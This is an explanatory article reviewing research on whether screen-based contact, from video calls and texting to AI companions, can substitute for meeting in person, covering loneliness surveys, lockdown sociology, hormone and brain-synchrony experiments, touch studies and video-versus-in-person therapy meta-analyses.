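# Does contact through screens replace physical community, and what does the answer imply for AI companions?

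## What counts as mediated contact, and when does it substitute for meeting in person?

Mediated contact is contact between people through a technology such as text, telephone, video or broadcast. People have kept up friendships by letter for centuries, but mediated contact's share of ordinary life grew sharply in 2020, when the COVID-19 pandemic closed churches, clinics and offices. Much of their activity moved to video, and some of it stayed there. In the same decade, millions of people began talking to AI companions, which are AI systems designed or used as a friend, partner or confidant. Replika and Character.AI sell companions or characters, and many other people use a general chatbot like ChatGPT as a companion.

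Psychologists, sociologists and lawmakers want to know whether mediated contact gives people what gathering in person gives them. They usually compare it with an embodied community, a group whose members regularly meet in the same place and know, help and expect things of one another, such as a parish or an amateur football club. Asking whether "screens" can replace such a group is too broad, because the word covers activities that have very little in common, such as a weekly hour with a therapist and a nightly hour of watching a stranger play video games.

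### Four features of contact

We can sort these cases fairly well by asking whether there is a living person at the other end, whether this particular individual gets a reply, whether the two are physically in the same place at the same time (which researchers call co-presence), and whether they belong to a group whose members know of the relationship and have some stake in it.

| Contact | Living person at the other end | Reply to this individual | Shared place | Surrounding group |
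|---|---|---|---|---|
| Congregation meeting in person | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Video therapy session | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Livestreamed service | Yes | Seldom | No | Partly, if the viewer knows the congregation |
| Favourite YouTuber | Yes | Seldom | No | Partly, through other fans |
| AI companion | No | Yes, from software | No | No |

The entries differ by degree. A prayer group on Zoom, where everyone can speak, is closer to the therapy session than to the livestream. Friendships that began online are also hard to classify as simply "real" or "virtual". Half of the US teenagers in the Digital Wellness Lab's *Where Teens Find Belonging* (2025) had friends they had never met in person, and those friends are living people who reply.

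An AI companion answers every message, at any hour, but strictly speaking it is not a form of mediated contact, because there is no second person to be in contact with. The YouTuber is nearly the opposite case, a person who does not know that the viewer exists. Psychologists call the viewer's one-sided attachment to the YouTuber a parasocial relationship.

The grid also helps in judging what a comparison can prove. Therapy by video differs from therapy in a consulting room more or less only in whether the two people share a place, so a difference in results would tell us something about co-presence. Watching a service at home instead of attending it changes the place, the replies and the group. If the people at home fare worse, we cannot tell from the comparison alone which of the three changes is responsible.

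### Loneliness, isolation and health

Loneliness is the unpleasant feeling of having less or poorer contact than one wants. Social isolation is having little contact with other people. A contented hermit is isolated without being lonely, and plenty of people are lonely in a marriage or a crowded office. An AI companion might well make a housebound widower less lonely, but it cannot make him less isolated, because it gives him no more contact with other people.

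Loneliness also has two time scales. Momentary loneliness is how lonely a person feels now, and it can change within minutes. Lasting loneliness is how lonely a person generally feels over weeks or months. Something can relieve momentary loneliness without changing lasting loneliness.

*Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (Gault, 2026) describes a survey by Gallup and Boston Children's Hospital of more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries. Six in ten said they often or always scroll through online content when lonely, and those who coped by scrolling rated it about as helpful as others rated time with friends in person. Yet respondents with strong in-person friendships felt lonely less often, while the quality of online-only friendships had no comparable link to loneliness. Asking only whether scrolling helps in the moment would therefore have given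 a much more favorable picture. These are correlations between people's own reports, and lonely people may find it harder to make strong friendships.

Researchers care about this partly because social ties are associated with physical health. In its 2025 report *From Loneliness to Social Connection*, the World Health Organization's Commission on Social Connection estimated that about one in six people worldwide is lonely and linked loneliness to some 871,000 deaths a year. It also connected loneliness and isolation with heart disease, stroke, depression and cognitive decline. The death figure rests on observational studies, and illness keeps people at home, so some of the association probably runs from poor health to loneliness. A lack of social ties could also plausibly harm health, because friends and relatives bring food, notice symptoms and nag people to see a doctor. A technology that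 eased the feeling of loneliness would not automatically provide that help, so users feeling better would not be enough to show that it had the health benefits of friendship.

### Substitution as a testable claim

A substitute gives about the same benefit as the thing it replaces, on a named outcome. "Video calls are a substitute for visits" is too vague to test. A testable claim names an outcome, a population and a comparator, which is what the study compares its treatment with (meeting in person, another activity, or nothing). For example, evidence could refute the claim that "among housebound people over 75, a weekly video call lowers lasting loneliness as much as a weekly visit does."

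Mediated contact can also complement or displace in-person contact. A complement adds to in-person contact without replacing it, as when friends who meet on Sundays also message during the week. Displacement is the loss of in-person contact because something else has taken the time for it or met the need for it. For example, someone who has already talked over a bad day with a chatbot may have plenty of time to ring a friend but no longer feel any reason to.

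In an invented town of 100 retired people, 60 go to a weekly lunch club and 40 go to nothing. Compared with going to nothing, the club lowers a member's score on a loneliness questionnaire by 6 points. A weekly video chat lowers it by 3 points, which is better than nothing but 3 points worse than the club.

Now the video chat becomes available to the whole town. The 40 people who had nothing take it up and gain 3 points each, for a total of 120. If 20 club members switch to video, they lose 3 points each, and the town is still 60 points better off. If 40 switch, the gains and losses cancel. If all 60 switch, the town ends up 60 points worse off than before. In all three cases, a study comparing video chat with nothing would correctly report a benefit of 3 points.

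The outcome is worse if the club needs a minimum attendance. Suppose that 30 members switch to video chat, and the other 30 are too few to pay for the hall. The club closes, and the remaining members are left with nothing and lose 6 points each. The town loses 150 points overall instead of gaining 30. Most of the harm falls on people who never used the video chat, so a study that followed only its users would miss it.

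### How to read a trial

In a real town, researchers would have to estimate the 6 and the 3. Comparing people who go to the club with people who don't would be a poor way to do this, because healthy and sociable people are more likely to go. In a randomised trial, researchers assign treatments at random. With enough participants, the groups start out alike on average, even in ways nobody thought to measure, so a later difference between them is evidence about the treatment.

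Questionnaires use different scales, so researchers often express a difference in standard deviations (SD), which measure how much people differ on an outcome. If loneliness scores in the town have an SD of 10 points, the club's effect is 0.6 SD and the video chat's is 0.3 SD. When scores follow a bell curve, an effect of 0.3 SD makes the average person less lonely than about 62% of the untreated group, rather than 50%. Many researchers still use the psychologist Jacob Cohen's rule of thumb, which treats 0.2 SD as small, 0.5 as medium and 0.8 as large.

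Chance also affects the result of any single trial, and a confidence interval shows by how much. If a trial were repeated 100 times, about 95 of the resulting 95% intervals would contain the true value. Suppose a trial assigns 50 people to the club and 50 to video, and happens to find exactly the true difference of 3 points in the club's favour. The interval runs from about 1 point in favour of video to about 7 points in favour of the club. Because that range includes zero, the researchers report "no significant difference".

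By construction, video delivers half the benefit of the club, but a trial of this size would fail to detect the difference about two times in three. Failing to detect a difference therefore doesn't show that video is as good as the club. With 400 people in each group, the same observed difference would have an interval from about 1.6 to 4.4 points, and video would clearly be worse.

To support a claim of substitution, researchers must run an equivalence trial, in which they state in advance the largest difference they would consider unimportant, perhaps 2 points, and then show that the whole confidence interval for the difference lies within that margin. A non-inferiority trial has to show only that the new treatment is not worse than the old by more than the margin. Readers can reasonably dispute the margin, since a mediocre replacement can pass if the margin is wide.

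The comparison group needs the same scrutiny. People randomly assigned to a waiting list get no company and no attention from the research team, so almost any friendly activity may look good by comparison. A trial in which an AI companion helps more than a waiting list would not show whether it helps more than a phone call to a sister.

### How many people use AI companions

Estimates of AI companion use vary widely, largely because surveys word the question differently. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026), a Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 US adults conducted in February 2026, found that about half used chatbots. *Search and work are the most common uses for chatbots* (Pew Research Center, 2026) breaks down use by purpose and reports that 10% of adults used them for emotional support or advice and 4% for companionship. Those shares were 20% and 7% among adults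 under 30, compared with 2% and 1% among those 65 and over (Pew Research Center, *1 in 5 adults under 30 say they get emotional support*, 2026).

Three months after the Pew fieldwork, another survey produced a figure several times larger. Elon University's *The Rise of AI Companions* (2026) classified 27% of US adults who use the internet as "AI companion users". This group included anyone who had used a chatbot in the past six months for at least one of seven purposes, including amusement or entertainment. The full tables from Rainie and Husser (2026), who ran the survey, show that 66% of this group had used AI for entertainment and 38% for personal advice, but only 20% for company when lonely and 9% for romantic chat. Twenty per cent of 27% is a little over 5% of adult internet users, which is close to Pew's 4%, so the two surveys' results differ much less than their headline figures suggest.

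Even within the Elon sample, answers changed with the wording of the question. When asked whether they considered AI a friend, 31% said yes, but only 17% described it as somewhat like a friend or confidante when the options included "just a tool" and "mostly a tool". Most of these users (59%) would still rather talk with friends or family, while 11% preferred talking with AI and 27% valued both about equally. Among the less sociable, 29% had turned to AI when lonely, compared with 15% of the most sociable.

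Estimates for teenagers vary even more. Common Sense Media's *Talk, Trust, and Trade-Offs* (2025), a survey of 1,060 Americans aged 13 to 17 by a group that advises families on media, found that 72% had used an AI companion at least once and 52% did so a few times a month or more. Its definition excluded homework help but included ChatGPT or Claude when teenagers used them as companions. Pew Research Center's *How Teens Use and View AI* (2026), which surveyed the same age group in autumn 2025 about specific activities, found that only 16% had used chatbots for casual conversation and 12% for emotional support or advice. Pew's narrower questions probably better measure how many teenagers confide in a chatbot, since "interacting with a companion" can mean trying out a cartoon character once.

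Newer surveys cover younger children but often combine different uses in one figure. *Most tweens and teens use AI for schoolwork and emotional support* (Chatterjee, October 2026) reported that four in five US teenagers used chatbots for those two purposes, but this figure does not give the share for either one alone. According to *Almost half of tweens have used an AI chatbot or companion* (Common Sense Media, 2026), nearly half of American children aged 9 to 12 had used "an AI chatbot or companion", although the most popular chatbots officially require users to be at least 13.

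The most recent international figure is from Gallup's November 2026 survey, in which 33% of respondents aged 15 to 22 had used AI as a companion. Gault reported that these respondents were lonelier than the others, and that young people with online-only friends were more likely to use AI this way. However, about 93% of the whole sample had at least one strong friendship in person. Gallup's researchers could not tell whether loneliness leads young people to AI or AI use affects their social lives, and they wrote that the patterns "do not establish whether AI companionship supplements or substitutes for human relationships".

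## What does meeting in person add to a call or a message?

The main difference between phoning a friend and visiting them is that a visit puts both people in the same place, so comparing calls with visits comes close to measuring what being together in person adds. Psychologists and sociologists disagree about what people get from being in the same room, and their answers have different implications for the telephone, video and text.

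### What a shared place might supply

The American sociologist Randall Collins has the most developed theory. He uses the term "interaction ritual" for any encounter in which people build up a shared feeling, from a Mass to a good lunch. Such a ritual, as Collins (2020), in *Social distancing as a critical test of the micro-sociology of solidarity*, describes it, has four ingredients:

1. People are close enough to see, hear and otherwise sense one another.
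2. They attend to the same thing and know that they are doing so.
3. They share a mood.
4. They fall into a common rhythm, as people do when they sing, clap or take turns in a lively conversation.

Attention and mood reinforce each other. A joke is funnier when others are laughing, and laughter makes people listen harder for the next joke. If this loop runs for long enough, people fall into a shared rhythm and leave with a feeling of belonging to the group and a confidence and enthusiasm that Collins calls emotional energy. Often the loop never starts, as at a dull party, so on this theory meeting in person doesn't guarantee these effects. They fade unless the group repeats the ritual, typically every week. *Emotional processes, collective behavior, and social movements*, a meta-analytic review of research on gatherings, describes the shared excitement in Collins's theory as a passing state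 with sustained effects, including the emblems and values that members carry away.

Collins thinks a shared place matters chiefly because it lets people see each other's eyes and posture, which show what they are attending to and how they feel about it. A technology that carried enough of those signals quickly enough could in principle serve the same purpose, and he accepts that future devices might produce quite strong rituals. With present technology, he expects remote contact to create weaker solidarity than meeting in person. The gap should be widest in large groups and in activities that depend on timing, such as singing, and narrowest among a few people who already know each other.

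Meeting in person allows touch, which neither a phone call nor a video call can transmit. If touch accounts for most of the benefit of a visit, adding a camera to a call should make little difference.

Meeting in person also allows for chance encounters. Someone has to decide to make a call, and people mostly call those they already know, so even a perfect video link would not replace running into a neighbour on the stairs. Without such encounters, some friendships would never start. This loss would emerge slowly, and a study of how people feel after a conversation would not detect it. In 2020, managers told reporters that remote work lacked unplanned meetings.

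### Lockdown as a test of the theory

Collins treated the lockdowns of 2020 as a natural experiment, meaning an event that changes people's circumstances roughly as an experimenter might. He relied on interviews, newspaper reports and his own counts of people walking in middle-class neighbourhoods and parks in California.

Several of Collins's examples fit his theory well. Some years earlier, a snowstorm had forced the board of a professional association to replace its meeting with a two-day conference call. When Collins later polled the members, 18 of 20 said they had disliked it. During the call, someone announced that the association had won a large grant, and nobody reacted. Collins thinks this is because people time their applause by looking at each other and find it embarrassing to clap alone. A court administrator told him in 2020 that online sessions helped morale in groups of about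 ten, but larger groups hardly talked.

His most interesting case is a 2013 Tunisian football match that the authorities closed to spectators. Fans at home tapped an app that played recorded cheering through loudspeakers in the stadium, and the cheering grew louder as more of them tapped faster. The fans were very enthusiastic despite being apart, and each could hear what the crowd was doing and add to it. This supports Collins's view that being in the same place matters because of the feedback it makes possible.

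Collins's observations in the streets are harder to explain. Solidarity between passers-by rose at first, although masks and distance should have reduced it by hiding faces and muffling voices. Before the pandemic, fewer than a fifth of encounters on his walks had included a greeting, but in early April 2020 almost everyone who stepped aside also waved or called out. Collins attributes the rise to a different process, described by the sociologist Georg Simmel, in which a common threat draws a group together. He had expected the effect to fade within about three months, and by late June he was recording only 3 greetings among 267 people in public parks.

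Collins deserves credit for making that prediction in advance, but his theory is hard to refute if he can use a second theory to explain any rise in solidarity. Lockdown also brought fear, illness and lost work, so low spirits in 2020 are weak evidence about the effect of screens. Collins concludes that remote solidarity exists but is "diluted in strength". That seems a reasonable hypothesis, but his material mostly gives examples of it rather than testing it.

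### Why text might bring people closer

Early theorists of communication by computer assumed that losing facial expression and tone of voice makes contact worse. *Day-to-day Social Interactions Online and Offline* (Elmer, Fernández and colleagues, 2025) groups these views as "cues-filtered-out" theories and contrasts them with the argument of Joseph Walther, a communication researcher, in the 1990s that the missing cues can be an advantage.

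Walther and Whitty (2020), in *Language, Psychology, and New New Media*, look back on Walther's "hyperpersonal model" of text communication after twenty-five years. They describe changes in how people present themselves, compose messages, interpret them and reinforce each other. Someone writing to a new acquaintance chooses what to reveal and can redraft an awkward sentence. The reader has little else to go on and tends to fill the gaps generously. Each then replies to a slightly idealized impression of the other, who tries to live up to it. After a month, the two may feel closer than if they had been meeting in person.

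The effect should be strongest between people who have never met, because people who have known each other for years have plenty of other evidence to go on. It should also be weaker on video, which shows the hesitations and bad lighting that text hides. On Walther's account, text could therefore do better than video, while theories that simply count cues predict the opposite. Walther also argued that people learn to express warmth in words if they have enough time, so a fifteen-minute experiment might underestimate text.

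The evidence on closeness is mixed. Elmer and colleagues cite work in which people disclosed more about themselves in person than through digital media, which fits poorly with Walther's account. Even someone who feels close to a pen friend may see hardly anyone in person.

### Hormones after a call or a message

In diary and interview studies, people choose whom they contact and how. Seltzer, Prososki and colleagues (2011), in *Instant messages vs. speech*, made that choice for 68 girls aged seven to twelve and their mothers. Each girl first gave a speech and did arithmetic in front of an audience trained to keep a blank face, a standard way of causing stress. The researchers then randomly assigned her to one of four groups of 17. For the next fifteen minutes, she sat with her mother, spoke to her by telephone, exchanged instant messages with her, or rested alone.

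The researchers measured cortisol, a hormone that tends to rise under stress, in the girls' saliva, and oxytocin, a hormone associated with bonding, in their urine. Half an hour after the stressful task, cortisol had fallen below its starting level in the girls who had been with their mothers and in those who had telephoned. It had risen by about the same amount in the girls who had messaged and in those who had seen nobody. Oxytocin was high after a visit or a call and low after messages or no contact.

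In this experiment, hearing the mother's voice seems to have mattered far more than being in the same place. Girls who could hug their mothers showed no measurable advantage over girls who could only hear them. That result is hard to reconcile with any theory in which touch provides most of the benefit of contact.

But the experiment was too small to show that a call is as good as a visit. The reported statistics imply that only about 54 girls were in the cortisol comparison, or 13 to 14 per group. With groups that small, the experiment could reliably detect only differences of about 1 standard deviation or more. The difference between calls and messages is better supported, because it was large enough to detect even with so few girls.

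Seltzer and colleagues also offer explanations unrelated to the voice. Girls of that age seldom messaged their mothers and might have responded differently to a friend. Many of the mothers typed slowly, so a girl wanting comfort may have spent much of the fifteen minutes waiting. Mothers today who have texted their children for years might comfort them better by message. The hormones are also a short-term measure of stress, and the researchers did not ask the girls whether they felt less lonely.

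### Synchrony between brains

Neuroscientists have looked for Collins's common rhythm in the brain. They record two people's brain activity at once, a method called hyperscanning, and calculate how closely the two signals are synchronized.

In *Generation WhatsApp*, Schwartz, Levy and colleagues (2024) recorded the brain activity of 65 mothers and their adolescent children, who were 12 on average. Each pair planned something pleasant, such as a camping trip, for three minutes face to face and for three minutes by text from separate rooms. To measure how much synchrony arises by chance, the researchers also matched each mother's recording with those of other people's children. Real pairs were more synchronized than these mismatched ones, even when texting. Of 16 possible links between the mother's and child's frontal and temporal areas, 8 were significantly stronger face to face than by text.

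The same laboratory had earlier compared in-person and video conversations in 62 pairs of mothers and children aged 10 to 14. It found nine significant links in person and only one by video, although the pairs behaved about as sociably in both. The count exaggerates the gap, because a link that just misses significance counts as zero. Still, the result suggests that seeing and hearing someone on a screen does not provide whatever produces synchrony in person.

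Eye contact may be part of the explanation. On an ordinary video call, a person who looks at the other's eyes on the screen appears to be looking elsewhere. Chuang and Hsu (2023), in *Pseudo-mutual gazing enhances interbrain synchrony during remote joint attention tasking*, used eye trackers to show each partner where the other was looking, and interbrain synchrony increased, as Collins would expect. If restoring one missing signal recovers some of the coordination, then being in the same place matters partly because it provides that signal.

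It is much less clear that more synchrony is better for anyone. Two people in the same room hear the same noises and see the same things, which can synchronize their brain signals even if they don't interact. Dolan (2025), in *Neural synchrony is shaped by both relationship type and task demands*, reports research in which passively sharing an experience sometimes produced more synchrony than interacting did. Mothers and children also showed less synchrony than adult friends or couples, though mothers are presumably no less attached to their children than friends are to each other. Schwartz and colleagues did find that pairs who smiled and laughed together for longer gained more right-frontal synchrony when they moved from text to talking. But we cannot learn from a few minutes of brain recordings whether a family that mostly texts is worse off a year later.

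### Touch, and who or what does the touching

There is far more research on touch. Packheiser, Hartmann and colleagues (2024), in a meta-analysis of how touch affects health, combined 137 studies that compared some form of touch with no touch. Across the 85 studies of adults and older children, touch improved health outcomes by an average of 0.52 standard deviations. The benefits were larger for pain (0.69), depression (0.59) and short-lived anxiety (0.64) than for sleep or heart rate.

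For the question of substitutes, the useful comparison is between human touch and touch by an object or robot:

| Who or what does the touching | Physical health benefit | Mental health benefit |
|---|---|---|
| A person | 0.51 SD | 0.58 SD |
| An object or robot | 0.56 SD | 0.34 SD |

Touch from objects or robots had as much physical benefit as touch from people, but less mental benefit, though still more than no touch. The difference in mental benefit was 0.24 SD, with a confidence interval from 0.04 to 0.44. That interval only just excludes zero, and Packheiser and colleagues made many comparisons without correcting for their number, so they warn that the difference could be a false positive. Only about 14 of the 85 studies involved objects or robots. Skin-to-skin contact might explain the advantage of human touch, but the test of that idea narrowly missed significance.

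Adults gained about as much from a health professional's touch (0.50 SD) as from a partner's, relative's or friend's (0.51). Newborns did better with a parent, but for adults the benefit doesn't seem to depend much on the relationship. A lonely adult could in principle get it from a massage therapist and still have no more friends than before.

These averages should be discounted somewhat. Small studies reported larger effects than big ones, which usually means that small studies with weak results went unpublished. Participants knew whether they were being touched, and most outcomes were measured immediately afterward. The typical adult study gave four 20-minute sessions, usually of massage, which is much more touch than most friends exchange when they meet. Packheiser and colleagues had enough adult studies to estimate separate effects on pain, sleep, mood and several other outcomes, but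 not on loneliness. Their review makes a good case that touch is worth having, but it doesn't measure how much of the value of an ordinary visit comes from touch.

### What people report in daily life

To find out how contact feels in daily life, researchers send short questionnaires to people's phones several times a day. With this method, called experience sampling, people don't have to remember how they felt weeks ago. Researchers can also compare how the same person feels with others and alone, so any difference can't be due to some people being more cheerful than others.

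In *Adolescents’ Real-Time Social and Affective Experiences of Online and Face-to-Face Interactions*, Achterhof, Kirtley and colleagues prompted 1,705 pupils at Belgian secondary schools ten times a day for six days in 2018 and 2019 to rate their feelings on scales from 1 to 7. The pupils were in the best mood when doing something with people in person, but the differences were very small. Positive mood was 0.12 points lower when they were alone and in contact with others online, and about another 0.15 points lower when they had no contact at all.

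Loneliness, by contrast, was 0.65 points lower in person than online, a much bigger gap, and did not differ significantly between being online and being alone. These averages suggest that online contact slightly improved the pupils' mood but did not change their momentary loneliness. But pupils may have started messaging when they were lonelier than usual. If messaging then brought their loneliness back to normal, the diary would show the same lack of difference.

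The pupils nevertheless felt more at ease, more appreciated and more as if they belonged with the people they were in touch with online than with the people around them, rating their online company 0.19 points higher. Achterhof and colleagues suggest this is because teenagers choose whom they message but cannot choose their classmates or parents. The pupils' positive mood was higher when they were with people in person and online at the same time than with either kind of contact alone, though they were also lonelier then than when they gave the people present their full attention.

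Achterhof and colleagues found little support for the view that popular teenagers benefit most from online contact, or for the rival view that isolated ones do. Among the measures of social skill and support they tried, the only detectable effect was that pupils with more social support got a slightly larger lift in mood from being online. The data have large gaps, since pupils answered only 42% of the prompts on average, and fewer than half of the pupils ever reported being alone and in contact online.

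Most diary studies of other groups also found more benefit from meeting in person. Elmer and colleagues list several in which people felt better, or less lonely, after face-to-face contact than after digital contact. The list includes work by Kroencke and colleagues (2023), who ran three studies with a total of more than 3,000 students in Texas.

A diary study in the German-speaking countries during lockdown measured each digital medium separately. Between October 2020 and June 2021, 411 adults, mostly women, completed 9,791 end-of-day questionnaires, recording how long they had spent on each kind of contact and answering 14 questions about their mental health. Time spent face to face predicted mental health better than time spent on any digital medium. Texting was the next best predictor, ahead of exercise and time outdoors. Video calls were barely related to mental health. Phone calls were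 unrelated to it except among single participants living alone, who felt better on days when they spent longer on the phone.

Video carries more cues than text, so if only the number of cues mattered, it should have beaten text easily. Walther's theory may explain why it didn't, as may the strain of watching one's own face for an hour. The strongest explanation is probably that many people's video calls that winter were work meetings, while their texts went to friends. People who are feeling well may also write more messages.

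### Why diaries cannot isolate the medium

Work meetings are one example of a general problem in comparing in-person and online contact. People do not choose between them at random. They go to a friend's house on Saturday evening and message a colleague from a delayed train. If a diary records only "in person" or "online", the measured difference between the two also includes the effects of who people were talking to and when.

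A made-up example shows how far this can mislead. Ana's mood is 6 out of 7 when she talks to a close friend and 4 when she talks to anyone else, whether in person or online. Eight of every ten conversations she has in person are with close friends, compared with four of every ten online. Her average mood is therefore 5.6 in person and 4.8 online. Her diary shows a 0.8-point advantage for meeting in person, several times the difference in mood among the Belgian pupils, but only because more of her in-person conversations are with close friends.

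Comparing Ana with herself does not remove the bias, which comes from differences among her own conversations. Researchers can ask whom she talked to and adjust for that, but they would also need to know why she called instead of visiting and how she felt beforehand.

The bias can also be in the opposite direction. The Belgian pupils preferred their online company but were still much less lonely in person. The quality of the company therefore probably does not explain that result, but their mood beforehand might.

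Elmer and colleagues tested whether better conversations explain why people feel better after meeting in person. Their main sample was 216 Spaniards in their late teens and twenties, who reported on 5,116 interactions in March 2022. They felt just as valued in digital conversations as in face-to-face ones, yet their well-being was higher after meeting. The difference apparently did not come from feeling more valued. Going out, moving about or having something to do may have lifted their mood as much as the talk did.

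In a second sample, of 22 students in the Netherlands who reported 1,386 interactions, digital conversations scored higher on quality than in-person ones, and well-being was no better after meeting in person. The sample is too small to settle anything, and 17 of the students were living in a different country from their families. Their digital conversations were probably often with a parent or an old friend, while many of the people they met in person were recent acquaintances. The study may therefore largely have compared old relationships with new ones.

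The history of a relationship seems to carry over from one medium to another. Among 205 American college students in the first months of the pandemic, those with more close friends at college were in better spirits while separated from them and had better conversations online. Collins observed a similar pattern in remote work, where people who had already met could keep up the tone of their relationship more easily than strangers could create one. A video call between old friends therefore draws on years of time together in person, and its success doesn't show that they could have built the friendship by video.

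Researchers could isolate the effect of the medium only by randomly assigning pairs of existing friends, week by week, to meet, call or write. The laboratory experiments assign the medium at random, but for a quarter of an hour at most and mainly with mothers and their children. The diary studies cover ordinary life, but their participants choose how to make contact. Both kinds of evidence favour meeting over text, at least for stress and momentary loneliness. There is much less evidence that meeting is better than a phone call, and in the one experiment that compared a call with a visit, the call did about as well.

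### When the alternative is no contact

Many people don't get to choose between a call and a visit. *Effect of Layperson-Delivered, Empathy-Focused Program of Telephone Calls on Loneliness, Depression, and Anxiety Among Adults During the COVID-19 Pandemic* (Kahlon et al., 2021) reports a trial with 240 clients of a charity that delivers meals to housebound people in central Texas. Nearly two-thirds were 65 or older, more than half lived alone, and all had at least one chronic illness. The trial randomly assigned them to four weeks of friendly calls or to no calls.

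The callers were sixteen people aged 17 to 23 with brief training in empathetic conversation. They rang every day for the first five days, and then each client could choose fewer calls, down to two a week. At the end of the month, the clients who had received calls scored 1.1 points lower on a loneliness scale from 3 to 9, a difference of 0.48 SD. They were also less depressed, by 0.31 SD, and less anxious, by 0.35 SD. On a second loneliness questionnaire, the difference was only 0.17 SD and was not statistically significant.

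Half a standard deviation is a respectable effect for a few short conversations with a student. The callers were strangers at first, so the clients didn't need a long friendship or a shared place to benefit. But the trial compared the calls with no calls, so it supports calling housebound people who have no visitors and gives no reason to replace visits with calls.

In HEAL-HOA, a later trial in Hong Kong (Kwok and colleagues, 2024), trained laypeople telephoned lonely older people who lived alone on low incomes. In the comparison group, callers simply chatted. In the other, they used behavioural activation, a technique from the treatment of depression in which the caller helps the person plan and carry out rewarding activities. Behavioural activation reduced loneliness more than chatting did, though both groups received friendly phone calls. The effect of a call therefore seems to depend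 partly on what the person does afterwards.

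## Does therapy work as well by video?

Researchers have compared screens with meeting in person more rigorously in psychotherapy than almost anywhere else. The study of phone calls to housebound Texans compared the calls only with no calls. The best therapy trials randomly assign patients to see the therapist on a screen or in a consulting room, and keep the treatment otherwise the same. Equal results would be about the most direct evidence possible that screens can substitute for meeting in person.

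Most of these trials use cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT), in which patients learn to identify unhelpful thoughts and habits and practise changing them between sessions. The outcome is nearly always a score for symptoms such as low mood, worry or nightmares.

### Twelve trials under strict rules

Many earlier reviews mixed video sessions with telephone calls or self-help websites. Meyer-Keirath and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing Video-Based and Face-to-Face Psychotherapy*, tried to isolate the effect of the video link. They accepted only randomised trials that compared live video with in-person therapy in adults with a diagnosed mental disorder. Treatment had to total at least 500 minutes, a health professional or trainee had to deliver it, and the video patients could have no more than a third of their sessions in person. They excluded group therapy.

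Meyer-Keirath and colleagues selected 12 trials, with 900 patients in total, from more than 11,000 records. At the end of treatment, the average difference in symptoms between video and in-person therapy was −0.09 SD (95% confidence interval −0.52 to 0.33), where a minus sign favours meeting in person. The difference is not statistically significant, but video could still be worse by about half a standard deviation, which most clinicians would care about, or better by about a third. The researchers rated the certainty of this evidence as low, partly because the interval is so wide and partly because only three of the 12 trials had a low risk of bias.

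The trials also covered a fairly narrow range of patients and therapies. Six were of treatments for post-traumatic stress disorder, many of them in US veterans, and 11 tested CBT. Results from veterans in a structured programme may not hold for a bereaved teenager in open-ended counselling.

### What the average hides

That confidence interval describes only the average effect across trials, not how much the effect varies between settings. Suppose video therapy were 1 SD better than in-person therapy in half of a country's clinics and 1 SD worse in the other half. The average difference would be zero, and a study of thousands of clinics could estimate it very precisely, even though the two formats would not be equivalent in any clinic.

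A prediction interval estimates where the true effect would probably fall in a new, comparable trial. In this example, it would stay wide however many clinics the researcher added. For the 12 video trials, the 95% prediction interval runs from −1.65 to 1.46. It combines the uncertainty in the average, which has a standard error of 0.19 SD, with the variation in true effects across trials and across the questionnaires within them. The estimates of Meyer-Keirath and colleagues imply that this variation has a standard deviation of about 0.68. The square root of 0.19² + 0.68² is about 0.7, and multiplying that by 2.2, the usual factor for 12 trials, gives roughly 1.55 in each direction from the average of −0.09.

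Taken at face value, these figures count against the idea that video can replace in-person therapy. If the true effects follow a bell curve, fewer than a quarter lie within 0.2 SD of zero. In the rest, one format would be noticeably better, but nobody could predict which.

But much of this spread comes from one unusual trial. Researchers in Iran treated people with medically unexplained pain using intensive short-term dynamic psychotherapy, which focuses on feelings the patient avoids rather than on exercises and homework. Patients improved when they met the therapist in person but not when they met by video. When Meyer-Keirath and colleagues left this trial out, the average moved to 0.03 and the share of the variation that lay between trials fell from 66% to 11%. They kept it in because removing it hardly changed the average. That is a fair reason to trust the average, but including the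 trial makes the prediction interval a poor guide to how video CBT would vary from clinic to clinic.

The Iranian result could still matter, because a therapy that depends on reading someone's face might well lose more of its effectiveness on a screen than one that depends on worksheets. The researchers blamed the lack of direct eye contact, which fits Chuang and Hsu's finding that restoring gaze information increased synchrony between people's brains. But a single trial can't show whether the result was due to the type of therapy, the diagnosis, the country or chance.

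### Why few trials can prove equivalence

The average trial in the review had about 33 patients in each group. Even if the two formats gave identical results, the confidence interval from a trial of that size would extend about half a standard deviation (SD) either way. Researchers would need about 175 patients per group to have an 80% chance of showing that video is no more than 0.3 SD worse, and nearly 400 per group for a margin of 0.2 SD. Few teams can recruit that many people who are willing to be randomly assigned to video or in-person therapy.

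Pooling small trials makes the estimate more precise but doesn't correct for flaws in how the trials were run. When patients drop out, skip sessions or receive half-hearted treatment, two therapies tend to look more alike than they are. The same flaws that make it harder to show that a new drug beats a placebo therefore make it easier to conclude that video works as well as an in-person visit.

### What earlier reviews found

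Earlier reviews had looser inclusion rules and so included more patients. *Live psychotherapy by video versus in-person* (Fernandez, Woldgabreal and colleagues, 2021) pooled 36 comparisons across many conditions. *Teletherapy Versus In-Person Psychotherapy for Depression* (Giovanetti, Punt and colleagues, 2022) covered only depressive symptoms. *Psychiatric Treatment Conducted via Telemedicine Versus In-Person Modality* (Shaker and colleagues, 2023) covered individual treatment by live video, including medication and education as well as psychotherapy. The largest review, *Therapist-guided remote versus in-person cognitive behavioural therapy* (Zandieh, Abdollahzadeh and colleagues, 2024), covered CBT by video, telephone or internet with a therapist involved.

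| Review | Comparisons pooled | Average difference | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fernandez and colleagues | 36 | 0.01 SD | −0.23 to 0.26 |
| Giovanetti and colleagues | 11 | 0.04 SD | −0.12 to 0.20 |
| Shaker and colleagues | 17 | −0.01 SD | −0.12 to 0.09 |
| Zandieh and colleagues | 51 | −0.02 SD | −0.11 to 0.07 |
| Meyer-Keirath and colleagues | 12 | −0.09 SD | −0.52 to 0.33 |

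The five reviews share many of the same trials, so their findings are not independent. Still, the intervals from Shaker's and Zandieh's reviews are narrow enough that anyone who regards 0.2 SD as the largest unimportant difference can conclude that the average difference is unimportant. Both teams rated the certainty of the evidence as moderate. In the depression review and in Shaker's, results also varied little between trials beyond what chance would produce, which is another reason to doubt that the effectiveness of video CBT differs greatly between clinics. Dropout was similar too. In Shaker's review, video patients were 1.07 times as likely as in-person patients to leave the trial, with an interval from 0.94 to 1.21.

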